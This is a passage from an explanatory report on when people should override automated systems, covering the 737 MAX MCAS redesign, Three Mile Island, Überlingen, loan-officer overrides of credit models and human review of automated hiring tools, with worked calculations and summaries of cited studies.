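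The redesign changed what the software can do:

- MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It activates only once for each high-angle event, and the pilot's switch cannot reset it.
- It stops while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose with the column alone.

Boeing also made the disagreement message a standard feature and added training on MCAS. The FAA now requires that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carry out a procedure. This is better than a longer checklist because it allows for pilots who are confused at first.

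The accidents had other causes too. AIN's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures by Boeing, FAA, and Crew* (2019) lists maintenance lapses and poor coordination between the pilots among the nine contributing factors in the Indonesian report. A well-maintained sensor would probably have prevented MCAS from activating on that flight, but because the design was unchanged, another faulty sensor could still have triggered it on a later one.

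### When overriding helps

Whether people should be free to override a machine depends on how often they are right when they do it, and on what is at stake each way. Let q be the share of overrides that are correct, G the gain from a correct one and L the loss from a wrong one. The average result of an override is

q × G − (1 − q) × L

This is positive, and a policy of overriding therefore helps, only if

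q > L ÷ (G + L)

In the lending example used earlier, a default cost the lender £500 and refusing a good customer cost it £100. A loan officer who overturns a refusal gains the lender £100 if the applicant repays and loses it £500 otherwise, so overturning refusals makes money only if more than 83 per cent of those applicants repay. Overturning approvals saves money if more than 17 per cent of those applicants would have defaulted. If the lender also counts £400 of harm to each wrongly refused applicant, the threshold for overturning refusals falls to 50 per cent. Lending data would be needed to establish how often loan officers are right.

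The value of q can be much lower than the person's general accuracy. Suppose a machine makes the right yes-or-no decision in 99 per cent of cases and a person in 90 per cent, and that their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, they disagree 108 times. The person is right in nine of those disagreements and the machine in 99. Someone who overrides the machine at every disagreement is therefore right one time in 12, and doing so does more good than harm only if a correct override gains more than 11 times what a wrong one loses.

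At Three Mile Island, wrongly cutting the emergency cooling wrecked the reactor, whereas correctly cutting it would mainly have made the pressure easier to control and given equipment some protection. The operators therefore needed to be nearly certain before cutting it, and one rising gauge was not enough evidence while the pressure was falling. Emergency procedures at Westinghouse-type plants now allow crews to stop emergency cooling only if several readings agree, including evidence that the water is well below boiling point. Crews can still override the system, but only in cases where q should be high.

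At Überlingen, either a correct or a wrong override could decide whether two aircraft collided. The gain and loss were therefore about equal, so overriding would be worthwhile only if pilots were right more than half the time. Pilots who manoeuvre against a command are unlikely to be right that often, because the other crew are probably obeying the matching command. A crew also cannot estimate their chance of being right from their own skill alone, because it depends on what the other crew do. The exceptions for stalls and terrain cover situations in which obeying is more likely to be fatal than overriding.

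On the 737 MAX, wrongly switching off MCAS would have done little harm. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* describes it as useful but not necessary for flying the aircraft. Failing to stop a faulty activation could kill everyone aboard. Even a weak suspicion justified an override, so the crews were right to counter MCAS. The formula assumes that an override works once someone decides on it, which the original design did not ensure.

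These are rough judgements, because no investigation measured G, L or q. Accident reports cannot supply q, because they seldom cover successes such as the override on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. An organisation that wants to know q has to record successes too.

### What reversal needs

To reverse an action, somebody needs a record of the earlier state, or at least a known safe state to return to. Somebody also needs the authority to order the change. Finally, the whole process has to finish before the harm becomes permanent:

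time to notice + time to decide + time to restore < time until the harm is fixed

| Action | State to return to | Who can order it | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a landing | A safe altitude on a published route | Either pilot, at many airlines | Once the crew have landed and selected reverse thrust |
| Shutting down a reactor | None at once, because the fuel keeps producing heat | The protection system or an operator | Once the fuel has overheated |
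| Reopening a refused loan | The saved application | A reviewer with power to lend | Once the applicant has lost the purchase |
| Reconsidering a rejected candidate | The saved application | The employer | Once someone else has accepted the job |

Pilots call an abandoned landing a go-around. The crew add power, climb and try again, which usually takes ten or fifteen minutes. It works well because the route is planned before the approach begins, crews practise it, and nobody has to prove that the landing would have failed. But each attempt uses fuel, so a crew cannot repeat it indefinitely.

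A reactor can still be in danger hours after it trips. An hour after a trip, the remaining heat in the 3,000-megawatt reactor described earlier could boil away roughly a tonne of water a minute at atmospheric pressure. At Three Mile Island, the trip worked but the core was still damaged. Likewise, an emergency stop button on any system whose effects continue after it stops doesn't show that those effects can be undone.

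A lender can reopen a refused loan if it has kept the application, the score, the reasons and the version of the model that produced them. Without the model version, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether the model made a mistake or has since changed. Suppose an applicant who was refused a car loan takes five days to ask for a review, the reviewer takes four, and payment takes one more. The loan arrives on the tenth day, which is too late if the seller held the car for only seven. A wrongly approved loan is harder to reverse, because the borrower may already have spent the money.

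A hiring decision is even harder to reverse once the job is filled. The employer may have every document and full authority to change its mind, but withdrawing the offer would harm the person who accepted it. It can pay the rejected candidate compensation or invite them to apply for the next vacancy, but neither restores the original chance. A legal deadline for reconsideration does not help if the employer fills the post before the deadline. The employer can keep the decision reversible by delaying the offer until candidates have had time to object, but its first choice may take another job in the meantime.

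## Human overrides of automated credit decisions

Lenders are better able than accident investigators to measure how often people are right to override a machine, because lenders record every application, score and decision, and whether each borrower repaid.

### From application to notice

Suppose someone applies to a bank for £8,000 to buy a car. The bank collects the application form, a credit bureau's record of the person's past borrowing, and perhaps a few months of account transactions. A statistical model turns these data into a score. Many lenders scale their scores so that a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. If the odds are 9 to 1 at a score of 600 and double every 20 points, the predicted probability of default is

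1 ÷ (1 + 9 × 2^((score − 600) ÷ 20))

This gives about 5 per cent at a score of 620, 10 per cent at 600 and 18 per cent at 580.

The bank sets a cut-off score, here 600, and adds policy rules that apply whatever the score, such as refusing anyone whose debt payments would exceed 40 per cent of their income. A loan officer decides applications in the referral band, here 580 to 620, and software decides the rest. The officer can approve the loan, decline it or make a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan. If the bank refuses, it sends the applicant a notice with its reasons.

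In a low-side override, a loan officer approves an application that would be declined on its score alone. For example, the officer might learn that an applicant with a score of 590 missed two payments while in hospital. In a high-side override, the officer declines an application that would be approved on its score alone, perhaps because the applicant's employer has just announced that it is closing.

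Override rates are hard to compare because lenders count overrides differently. In the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of views from lenders, researchers and community groups, the economist Stanley Longhofer calls "override" a misnomer in mortgage lending. He says lenders use the score to sort applications into yes, no and maybe, and a person must always judge the maybes. One bank can therefore record an override where another would record an ordinary referral.

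### When an override pays

Suppose the car loan earns the bank £600 if the borrower repays and loses it £5,400 if the borrower defaults. By the override condition, low-side overrides make money only if the officer is right more than 5,400 ÷ 6,000, or 90 per cent, of the time, which means fewer than 10 per cent of these loans can default. If 8 out of 100 default, the bank gains £12,000, and if 12 default, it loses £12,000.

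A high-side override avoids the loss on an applicant who would have defaulted but gives up the gain on one who would have repaid, so these overrides pay if more than 10 per cent of the applicants the officer turns away would have defaulted. Both calculations leave out the cost of the officer's time.

A bank can easily misjudge its officers by comparing overridden loans with ordinary ones. Suppose ordinary loans default 3 per cent of the time, and low-side overrides, which approve applicants who scored below the cutoff, default 8 per cent of the time. The overrides still make money. If those applicants scored about 590, their predicted default rate was about 14 per cent. Provided that the score was accurate, the lower actual rate suggests good judgement, because the officers must have picked out safer applicants than the score could.

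### Why lenders see only some of their mistakes

A lender can check a low-side override by waiting to see whether the borrower repays, but it can't check a high-side override this way because it never made the loan.

| Score | Officer | What the lender later learns |
|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | Approves | Whether the borrower repaid |
| Below the cut-off | Approves (low-side override) | Whether the borrower repaid |
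| Above the cut-off | Declines (high-side override) | Nothing about repayment |
| Below the cut-off | Declines | Nothing about repayment |

Loan officers who approve applicants too freely will eventually have to explain defaults, but those who reject too many good applicants will still have an excellent record, because the few loans they approve will mostly be repaid. Officers therefore learn to be cautious, unless the bank pays them for loan volume.

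Overriding a credit model without recording why distorts the data that engineers use to build the next one. Suppose officers approve some applicants with scores around 590, choosing those with a convincing explanation for their missed payments, and 8 per cent of them default. If the bank has not recorded the explanations, missed payments will look less risky in the data than they are. An engineer might then lower the cut-off and approve applicants like those whose explanations the officers did not believe.

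The most reliable remedy is to approve a random sample of applicants who would otherwise be declined. If 20 per cent of them default, the bank loses an average of £600 per loan, so a trial of 200 loans would cost about £120,000 and measure the default rate to within five or six percentage points. A cheaper method is to check credit bureau records for declined applicants who borrowed elsewhere, but these people may differ from those nobody would lend to, and may have borrowed on different terms.

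### How overridden loans have performed

The largest study of low-side overrides used more than a million loan applications to German savings banks. An early version reported that the banks accepted 97.8 per cent of applications and that more than 16 per cent of the acceptances were overrides, mostly based on soft information. Soft information is what an officer knows but cannot easily enter in a form, such as why a customer fell behind on payments, whereas hard information, such as income or the number of missed payments, can be recorded in a database.

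Out of every 1,000 applications, the officers approved at least 156 by override and the banks declined only 22. The later version, *Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions* (Steffen, Puri and Rocholl, 2012), qualifies the earlier account of soft information, reporting that officers relied on it mainly for customers without a credit history, such as young people. For customers with a history, they mostly reinterpreted hard information, such as heavy use of a credit line.

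Steffen and colleagues found no evidence that loans approved at an officer's discretion performed differently from other loans. Loans that fail the bank's rules ought to perform worse, so either the officers chose well or the rules were not separating good risks from bad ones. The study provides little evidence about refusals, because the banks refused almost nobody. Its findings also may not apply to online lenders, because officers at a local savings bank often know their customers better than an online lender's staff do.

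*Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) gives firmer evidence, from a randomised experiment, on what discretion adds to a modern model. The experiment used a credit-scoring platform for suppliers that let business customers pay later. The platform's neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time, then recommends a credit limit. In the 2019 manuscript, half of the 428 suppliers received a slider for moving the score and the limit up or down. The other half saw only the machine's recommendation, but could still depart from it when they lent.

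The suppliers with the slider ended up with customers who paid more promptly and had better credit scores. But the improvement in credit risk came entirely from very opaque private firms, with no public accounts and no social media presence. For all other firms, the extra discretion made no detectable difference. It worsened credit risk for customers that several suppliers were competing over, though these suppliers also won more orders. They may have accepted the extra risk deliberately, which would be an error by the standard of a model trained only to predict late payment.

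The experiment was short, and trade credit differs from a car loan because the lender is also trying to sell something. Costello sits on the platform's advisory board. Even so, it makes sense that a person would add the most where the model has the least data.

### When loan officers add value to an AI recommendation

At a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, loan officers made the credit decisions until 2020, and an AI system made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have decided after seeing the AI's recommendation. The lender brought people back partly because regulators had capped its interest rates, so it could no longer cover a high risk by charging more.

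The system now uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The lender then assigns the case at random to an officer, who interviews the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the lender would have earned on the AI's terms.

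On average, the officers increased profit, mostly by changing loan sizes. They added more when their notes contained soft information, such as whether relatives would support the borrower or why the borrower was involved in a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the same town as the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working at peak hours or around public holidays. They also did worse when they asked for hard information that the AI had already processed, which Chen and colleagues treat as a sign that the officer distrusted the AI.

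These effects were modest. The largest was about 24 per cent of a standard deviation, or roughly 1.4 per cent of the amount lent. Because of one-sided feedback, the comparison also covers only approved loans, which leaves out every applicant whom the AI would have accepted but an officer turned away. If officers refused many good customers, the lender lost profit that the study could not measure.

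### Pay and the quality of judgement

An officer's accuracy also depends on what the bank rewards. In 2005, a large US commercial bank changed the pay of about half of its small-business loan officers in New England. The bank cut their fixed salary by 20 per cent and offered a bonus based on the amount they lent, the number of loans and how fast they decided. It chose these officers according to which of two old personnel systems held their records. The two groups' applications and loans had looked alike the year before, although the selection was not random.

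*Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018) reports that officers on the new scheme made 31 per cent more loans, that their loans were 15 per cent larger, and that the default rate rose by 24 per cent, which would take a rate of 4 per cent to about 5. On paper, the approved borrowers looked no riskier than before. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers had stopped acting on unfavourable soft information, so they approved applicants with good files whom they would previously have doubted.

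In effect, the bonus discouraged high-side overrides, whose benefits are invisible. As a safeguard, the bank excluded officers from the bonus if reviewers found more than 5 per cent of their approvals unsatisfactory. But a reviewer reading the file would see the same reassuring figures the officer had chosen to rely on.

A change in how people used the system also made the bank's credit model less reliable. The model stopped predicting defaults well for these officers' loans, mainly those larger than the loans in the data used to build it.

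### Overriding by changing the data

A bank might respond by forbidding overrides, as one large European bank did for consumer loans. Its officers entered the applicant's details, the software calculated a rating from 1 (best) to 24, and no officer could approve an application that missed the cut-off. But officers could change the details and ask for a new rating. They earned a bonus of up to 25 per cent of their salary based on the volume and terms of their loans, and later defaults did not reduce it.

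Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, found widespread manipulation by loan officers in a sample of almost a quarter of a million applications. Low performers did more of it towards the end of the year. An earlier working paper, *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013), shows that officers did this by requesting repeated ratings, with 442,255 requests for 242,011 applications. They tried again much more often when the first rating had just missed the cut-off. When the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009, the jump in repeated requests moved to 11 as well.

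In one case, an officer entered an application for a €4,000 loan for a customer who had debts of €23,000 and earned €1,900 a month. The application was rated 12, one notch short of passing. The officer changed the recorded income to €1,950 and the debts to €10,000, which produced a passing rating of 11. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, but the application failed again. The officer changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

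After Berg and colleagues allowed for differences between loans, customers and officers, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts was associated with a default rate 10 to 15 per cent higher. Default rates were also higher when the attempts followed each other quickly. Some repeated attempts must have been honest corrections, but these should have made the rating more accurate, so they would not explain the extra defaults. In the published article, Berg and colleagues estimate that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

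The bank's official records would have shown no overrides, because they contained only the last attempt. A little-used risk-management system had stored the earlier attempts, mostly without the officers' knowledge. Any lender that restricts overrides needs to keep every version of the data and look for clusters of applications that barely pass.

### Automated and manual underwriting

Several studies compare decisions by people with decisions by software, which does not show whether a person improves on the software's advice. In a US experiment, a lender randomly assigned 140,000 car loan applications to human or automated underwriting, the assessment of whether to lend and on what terms. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that the automated loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit and had a 6.8 per cent lower default rate.

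Underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On risky and complex ones, the underwriters' results fell sharply while the software's stayed fairly steady. This is a problem for referral bands, which usually send the hard cases to people. Incentives may again be part of the explanation, because the gap was wider at thresholds where the underwriters' interests could conflict with the lender's. Chen and colleagues explain that these underwriters had a reason to underprice loans to win business.

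Part of the explanation is probably how loan officers process information. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) separated small-business loan officers' decisions into the parts that followed from hard and soft information. A machine-learning model used the hard information substantially better than the officers did. That suggests officers should look for facts missing from the file and let the model weigh the recorded figures. A case is worth referring to an officer if such facts are likely to exist, but not just because it is complex.

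A change in government policy provides a much larger test. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures US mortgages against default. Until August 2016, it required lenders to underwrite by hand any application from a borrower with a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43 per cent of income. It then let lenders rely on its automated system instead.

Before the change, loans tended to bunch just under the 43 per cent line. Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024), in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, used this bunching to estimate how many loans the old rule had prevented. They found that lending to the affected borrowers grew substantially while default risk hardly changed. White and higher-income borrowers gained most. If manual underwriters had been screening out hidden bad risks, defaults should have risen without them, so Gao and colleagues see only a limited role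 for human discretion in most of these loans.

Manual underwriting takes staff time, and under the old rule some lenders may have turned away borrowers who needed it to avoid the extra work. The policy change removed that work as well as the underwriter's judgement, so the growth in lending does not measure how often underwriters were wrong. In March 2019 the FHA again required manual underwriting for some applicants with low credit scores and high debts, to reduce its credit risk (Brooks, 2019, *Manual Underwriting for Higher-Risk FHA Loans*).

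### How a score changes the way people judge risk

Experiments with lay participants can isolate the effect of showing someone a score. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) asked online workers to predict outcomes for loan applicants and criminal defendants with the help of a risk model. The workers could not tell how accurate the model or their own predictions were, and they did not rely on the model more when it performed better. People who cannot judge the model's accuracy or their own have no good way to choose which recommendations to override.

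In a second experiment, published in 2021, Green and Chen had 2,140 lay participants make decisions in simulated government settings, including a home-improvement loan programme. Seeing the model's risk estimate made participants more risk-averse in the loan decisions, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3 per cent. Governments accept some defaults in such programmes so that people can repair their homes. The estimate focused participants on the risk of default, so better predictions did not necessarily lead to better decisions.

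Loan officers have more training and more at stake than online workers, but a European Commission experiment found that banking and hiring professionals also followed discriminatory advice about as often as fair advice. Tian Lu ran a field experiment with loan officers and reports, in an interview in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), that they made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations. A similar instruction did not help Skitka's students, but loan officers can also look for evidence outside the file.

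### Supervising overrides

Overrides can also be unfair. A model applies the same formula to everyone, but an officer may listen to one applicant's explanation and not another's. In its introduction to the San Francisco Fed collection, a Federal Reserve committee warns that inconsistent overrides can amount to unlawful discrimination. One contributor, Dan Immergluck, cites Deposit Guaranty, a bank whose override process favoured non-minority applicants. He adds that a lender can report few overrides of its own while the brokers who bring in its customers show the same favouritism.

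A lender can check for racial disparities in overrides by comparing applicants with similar scores. Suppose the automated system refuses applicants who score between 580 and 599, and officers then approve 60 of 400 white applicants in that range (15 per cent) but only 16 of 200 Black applicants (8 per cent). The difference might have a lawful explanation, such as documented income that is not counted in the score. The lender can find out only if officers recorded their reasons for each approval and for each refusal they left in place.

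Kevin Stein, a community advocate, proposes in the same collection that only a few senior staff should have the power to override. That should make decisions more consistent, but senior staff rarely meet the applicant and may lack the soft information that makes an override worthwhile. A compromise is to let the officer gather and record the evidence while a second person decides. At Fifth Third Bank, according to its contributor, Chris Aldridge, a committee met weekly to review every mortgage refusal to a minority applicant.

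Bank supervisors focus more on the model than on individual decisions. In April 2026, the three main US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It emphasises "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, the independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed.

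The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. It covers traditional credit scores and other AI models but excludes AI agents and generative AI, which produces text or images. A bank that uses a language model to summarise applicants' letters for its loan officers must therefore devise its own controls for that step, even though the summary could influence an override as much as the score does.

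The 2011 text told banks to track how overrides performed. It treated frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as signs that the model needed revision. The monitoring section of the 2026 text omits this advice, though it still recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. The old advice remains sound. If officers keep approving people with medical debts and those people keep repaying, the bank should consider changing how the model treats medical debts, so that decisions no longer depend on which officer an applicant gets.

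### What a refused applicant is told

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require US lenders to explain a refusal. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. An adverse-action notice must give the specific main reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary on the rule suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

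If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the credit bureau, disclose the score it used, and tell the applicant that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. An applicant who was refused because the report listed a default by someone with the same name then has a way to discover the error.

The reasons must also match the stage at which the application was declined. If software declined it on the score alone, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If it passed the score and an officer then declined it, they must come from the officer's assessment. If it fell in the referral band and an officer declined it, the commentary requires reasons from both. A high-side override therefore needs a reason that the bank is willing to put in writing. This is a useful check, because the bank will never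 have repayment data to test the decision.

Complex models make it harder to give accurate reasons for a credit decision, because a variable's effect on the score can depend on many others. In circulars published in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders using complex models must still give specific reasons, and that choosing the closest item on a sample form is not enough if it does not reflect the actual reason. The basic duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it would remain even if the Bureau withdrew the circulars.

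A notice that lists "two missed payments in the past year" can prompt an applicant with a score of 590 to send the bank a hospital letter explaining them. The federal notice rules do not require anyone at the bank to read the letter and reconsider the decision. Some state laws do provide rights to review, and the EU's highest court considered such rights in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores.

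## Human review of automated hiring decisions

A lender can approve every applicant who qualifies, but an employer with one vacancy must reject all but one applicant. Good candidates get rejected even when nobody has made a mistake, so a mistaken rejection is hard to notice. Employers also seldom give rejected applicants the specific reasons that US lenders must give.

### From job advert to job offer

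Suppose 400 people apply for one job, as in the earlier CV ranker example. Employers differ in how much they automate, but software and people might divide the work as follows.

| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Posting | Distributes the advert and may choose which users of a job site see it | Write the requirements |
| Parsing | Turns each CV into fields such as job titles, dates and skills | Usually nothing |
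| Scoring | Ranks the CVs, or scores a test, a game or a recorded interview | Choose the criteria or the cut-off in advance |
| Shortlisting | Puts the top 20 applications in front of a recruiter | Read some or all of the 20 |
| Choice | Schedules interviews and may summarise them | Interview about five people and make an offer |

An error at an early stage carries through to later stages. If the software misreads an applicant's dates and records a three-year gap, the ranker uses the wrong work history. A recruiter who opened the CV would see the mistake at once, but recruiters open only the CVs of the top 20 applicants.

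Employers are under growing pressure to automate the early stages of hiring. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) reports that companies receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as they did in 2022.

### Rejections that nobody sees

A recruiter who reads only the top 20 applications can reject unsuitable people the ranker placed there (false positives) but cannot find suitable people it ranked too low (false negatives). Suppose 40 of 400 applicants could do the job well, and the ranker puts 12 of them in the top 20. A perfect recruiter would remove the other eight people from the list, but the 28 suitable applicants below the cut would still be rejected.

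The employer may not mind, because 12 good candidates are plenty for one job. The harm falls on the 28, and it is worse if the ranker consistently places people of one sex, race or age group too low.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines automated screening by the vendor pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each position, the vendor trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from people chosen at random from its database. The model then marked each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend".

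On average, 41.8 per cent of applications received a "do not recommend", after which a hiring manager was unlikely to consider them. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, so roughly 1,000 received this recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections, although their data do not include the employers' final decisions. They argue that nobody could review so many applications by hand. At one minute each, reading all 2,404 would take 40 hours, but reading a random 100 of the 1,000 that were not recommended would take less than two hours.

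Employers can miss a model's bias if they look only at the people it recommends. US regulators use a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Bommasani and colleagues found that one vendor's recommendations met this standard when all positions were pooled. When they looked at each position separately, about one in ten of those with enough data fell short for Black applicants by more than chance would explain. A recruiter who has only a list of recommended candidates for one job cannot see this disparity.

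Applicants who are wrongly rejected can try another employer, but this helps less if both employers use the same vendor. The vendor pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent got a "do not recommend" for all ten, which is more than independent decisions would produce. The reactor trip system has a similar weakness, because four channels with the same faulty software can fail together.

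*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21 per cent of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a review. A recruiter can take part in the decision by clicking "reject all" for applicants below a cut-off, without reading any of their applications.

### How reviewers respond to biased advice

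The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers correct a biased recommendation when they do see the candidates, using 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

In the study, 528 members of the public played the applicants. For the hiring part, they added up numbers for five minutes. For the lending part, they received money and decided how much to pay back. Each professional then made 12 choices between two applicants, and earned more if the chosen applicant had performed well. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

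About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, according to their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

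The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. They did not follow either very closely, choosing the applicant with the clearly better grade only about 55 per cent of the time. Even so, the AI changed whom they chose. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the generic AI were biased against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups.

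Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals trusted the AI too little, because most would have earned more by always following it. This comparison probably makes the AI look better than it is, because it was trained on the results of the same 528 applicants it was used to assess. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An employer that wants its reviewers to catch discrimination therefore has to tell them that this is part of their job.

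Wilson and colleagues, at the University of Washington and Indiana University, found that people followed biased advice much more closely. They asked 528 online participants to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two CVs belonged to white men and two to Black, Hispanic or Asian men. These four candidates were about equally well qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the fifth candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

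Without AI, or with neutral advice, participants favoured white and non-white candidates about equally. When the simulated AI recommended only the white candidates for high-status jobs, participants picked a white majority 90 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when it recommended only the non-white candidates. Wilson and colleagues also tested a milder bias, modelled on that of real language models. For high-status jobs, this AI favoured white candidates about 74 per cent of the time, and participants did so 75 per cent of the time. Many participants who rated the advice as poor still shifted their choices towards it.

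Participants had little reason to resist the advice, because the four good candidates were equally qualified and the AI's recommendation conveniently broke the tie. They also earned a flat fee regardless of how well they chose. Each participant saw biased advice in at most two rounds, too few to notice a pattern. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people would follow an AI in rejecting a clearly better candidate. It is stronger evidence about close decisions, where a small bias can affect many people without any single choice looking wrong.

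The Commission's professionals may have followed the advice so much less because their task was different. The applicants they reviewed differed in education, income and interview score, so the reviewers could form their own views. They were also professionals with money at stake. Reviewers in both experiments still moved towards the AI's bias and did not reliably correct it.

### Recruiters who can search beyond the list

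A study of real recruiters in Denmark gives a more favourable picture of human oversight. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 recruiting tasks at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, from April 2023 to July 2025. For each vacancy, an algorithm recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could review or skip this list, and could then search the database themselves. They did not see candidates' names, photos or gender.

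Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance with a ratio:

ratio = share of available women selected ÷ share of available men selected

A ratio of 1 means recruiters contact women and men at the same rate. At a ratio of 0.7, recruiters who contacted 100 of every 10,000 men in the database would contact 70 of every 10,000 women.

| Who chose the candidates | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| The algorithm's top recommendations alone | 0.699 |
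| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.854 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and the algorithm together produced the fairest result. But recruiters chose when to skip the list, often according to the industry or the difficulty of the job. The gap between the averages, 0.813 and 0.854, might therefore reflect different kinds of vacancies. The paper also reports this gap as 0.063, although the averages differ by only 0.041.

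A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. Where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.710 among the algorithm's top recommendations and 0.854 among the people recruiters contacted. It was 0.791 among the candidates they took from the list and 0.876 among those they found by searching afterwards, so much of the improvement came from people who were not on the algorithm's list.

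The Danish recruiters may have done better than the reviewers in the two experiments because the recruiters could correct false negatives, whereas the reviewers could only choose among the candidates they were given. The ratio does not show that the recruiters chose better candidates, since it compares women and men in the whole database rather than those qualified for each job. The study covers only gender, and Kaya works for Jobindex.

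### Better software and less effort

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether more accurate advice makes recruiters less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability, and asked the recruiters to select candidates on that ability alone. This gave him a correct answer for every application, which real hiring almost never provides.

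Some recruiters worked without AI, and others used an AI whose accuracy they knew to be 75, 85 or 100 per cent. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged 32 without feedback. Each earned an hourly wage and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Recruiters given an AI that was 85 per cent accurate spent less time on each application than those given one that was 75 per cent accurate, and followed its advice more often. They were also less accurate themselves. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that took account of the recruiters' confidence, but not in their yes-or-no decisions.

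The economist Jason Collins draws a different lesson from the same results. In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), he estimates from the paper's tables that recruiters were right 72.3 per cent of the time without AI, 75.4 per cent with the weaker AI and 74.4 per cent with the better one. A recruiter who always followed the better AI would have been right about 85 per cent of the time, so following its advice cannot explain the low score. In every 100 applications, recruiters with the better AI must have overturned about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones. With the weaker AI, good and bad overrides roughly cancelled out.

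Collins would remove people from such simple prediction tasks, and he is right on these numbers. An employer would gain nothing by buying the weaker AI to keep its recruiters alert. Dell'Acqua's finding about effort still matters for jobs where the recruiter has information that the software lacks, because a recruiter who spends less time on each application is less likely to use that information. Collins also doubts that the small difference in accuracy would replicate. He points out that the two groups read slightly different descriptions of their AI, so something other than the AI's accuracy may have affected them.

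### Managers who overruled a job test

Employment records can show how overrides turn out over months, while experiments last only about an hour. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm turned applicants' answers to an online questionnaire into a green, yellow or red score. Managers saw the score but could hire whomever they liked. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants.

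The main measure of success was how long workers stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, which was expensive because firms spent the first weeks on paid training. Workers hired after a firm introduced the test stayed substantially longer than those hired before, so the scores contained useful information.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant with a yellow score over one with a green, or a red over a yellow or green. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when Hoffman and colleagues allowed for applicants' scores. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers.

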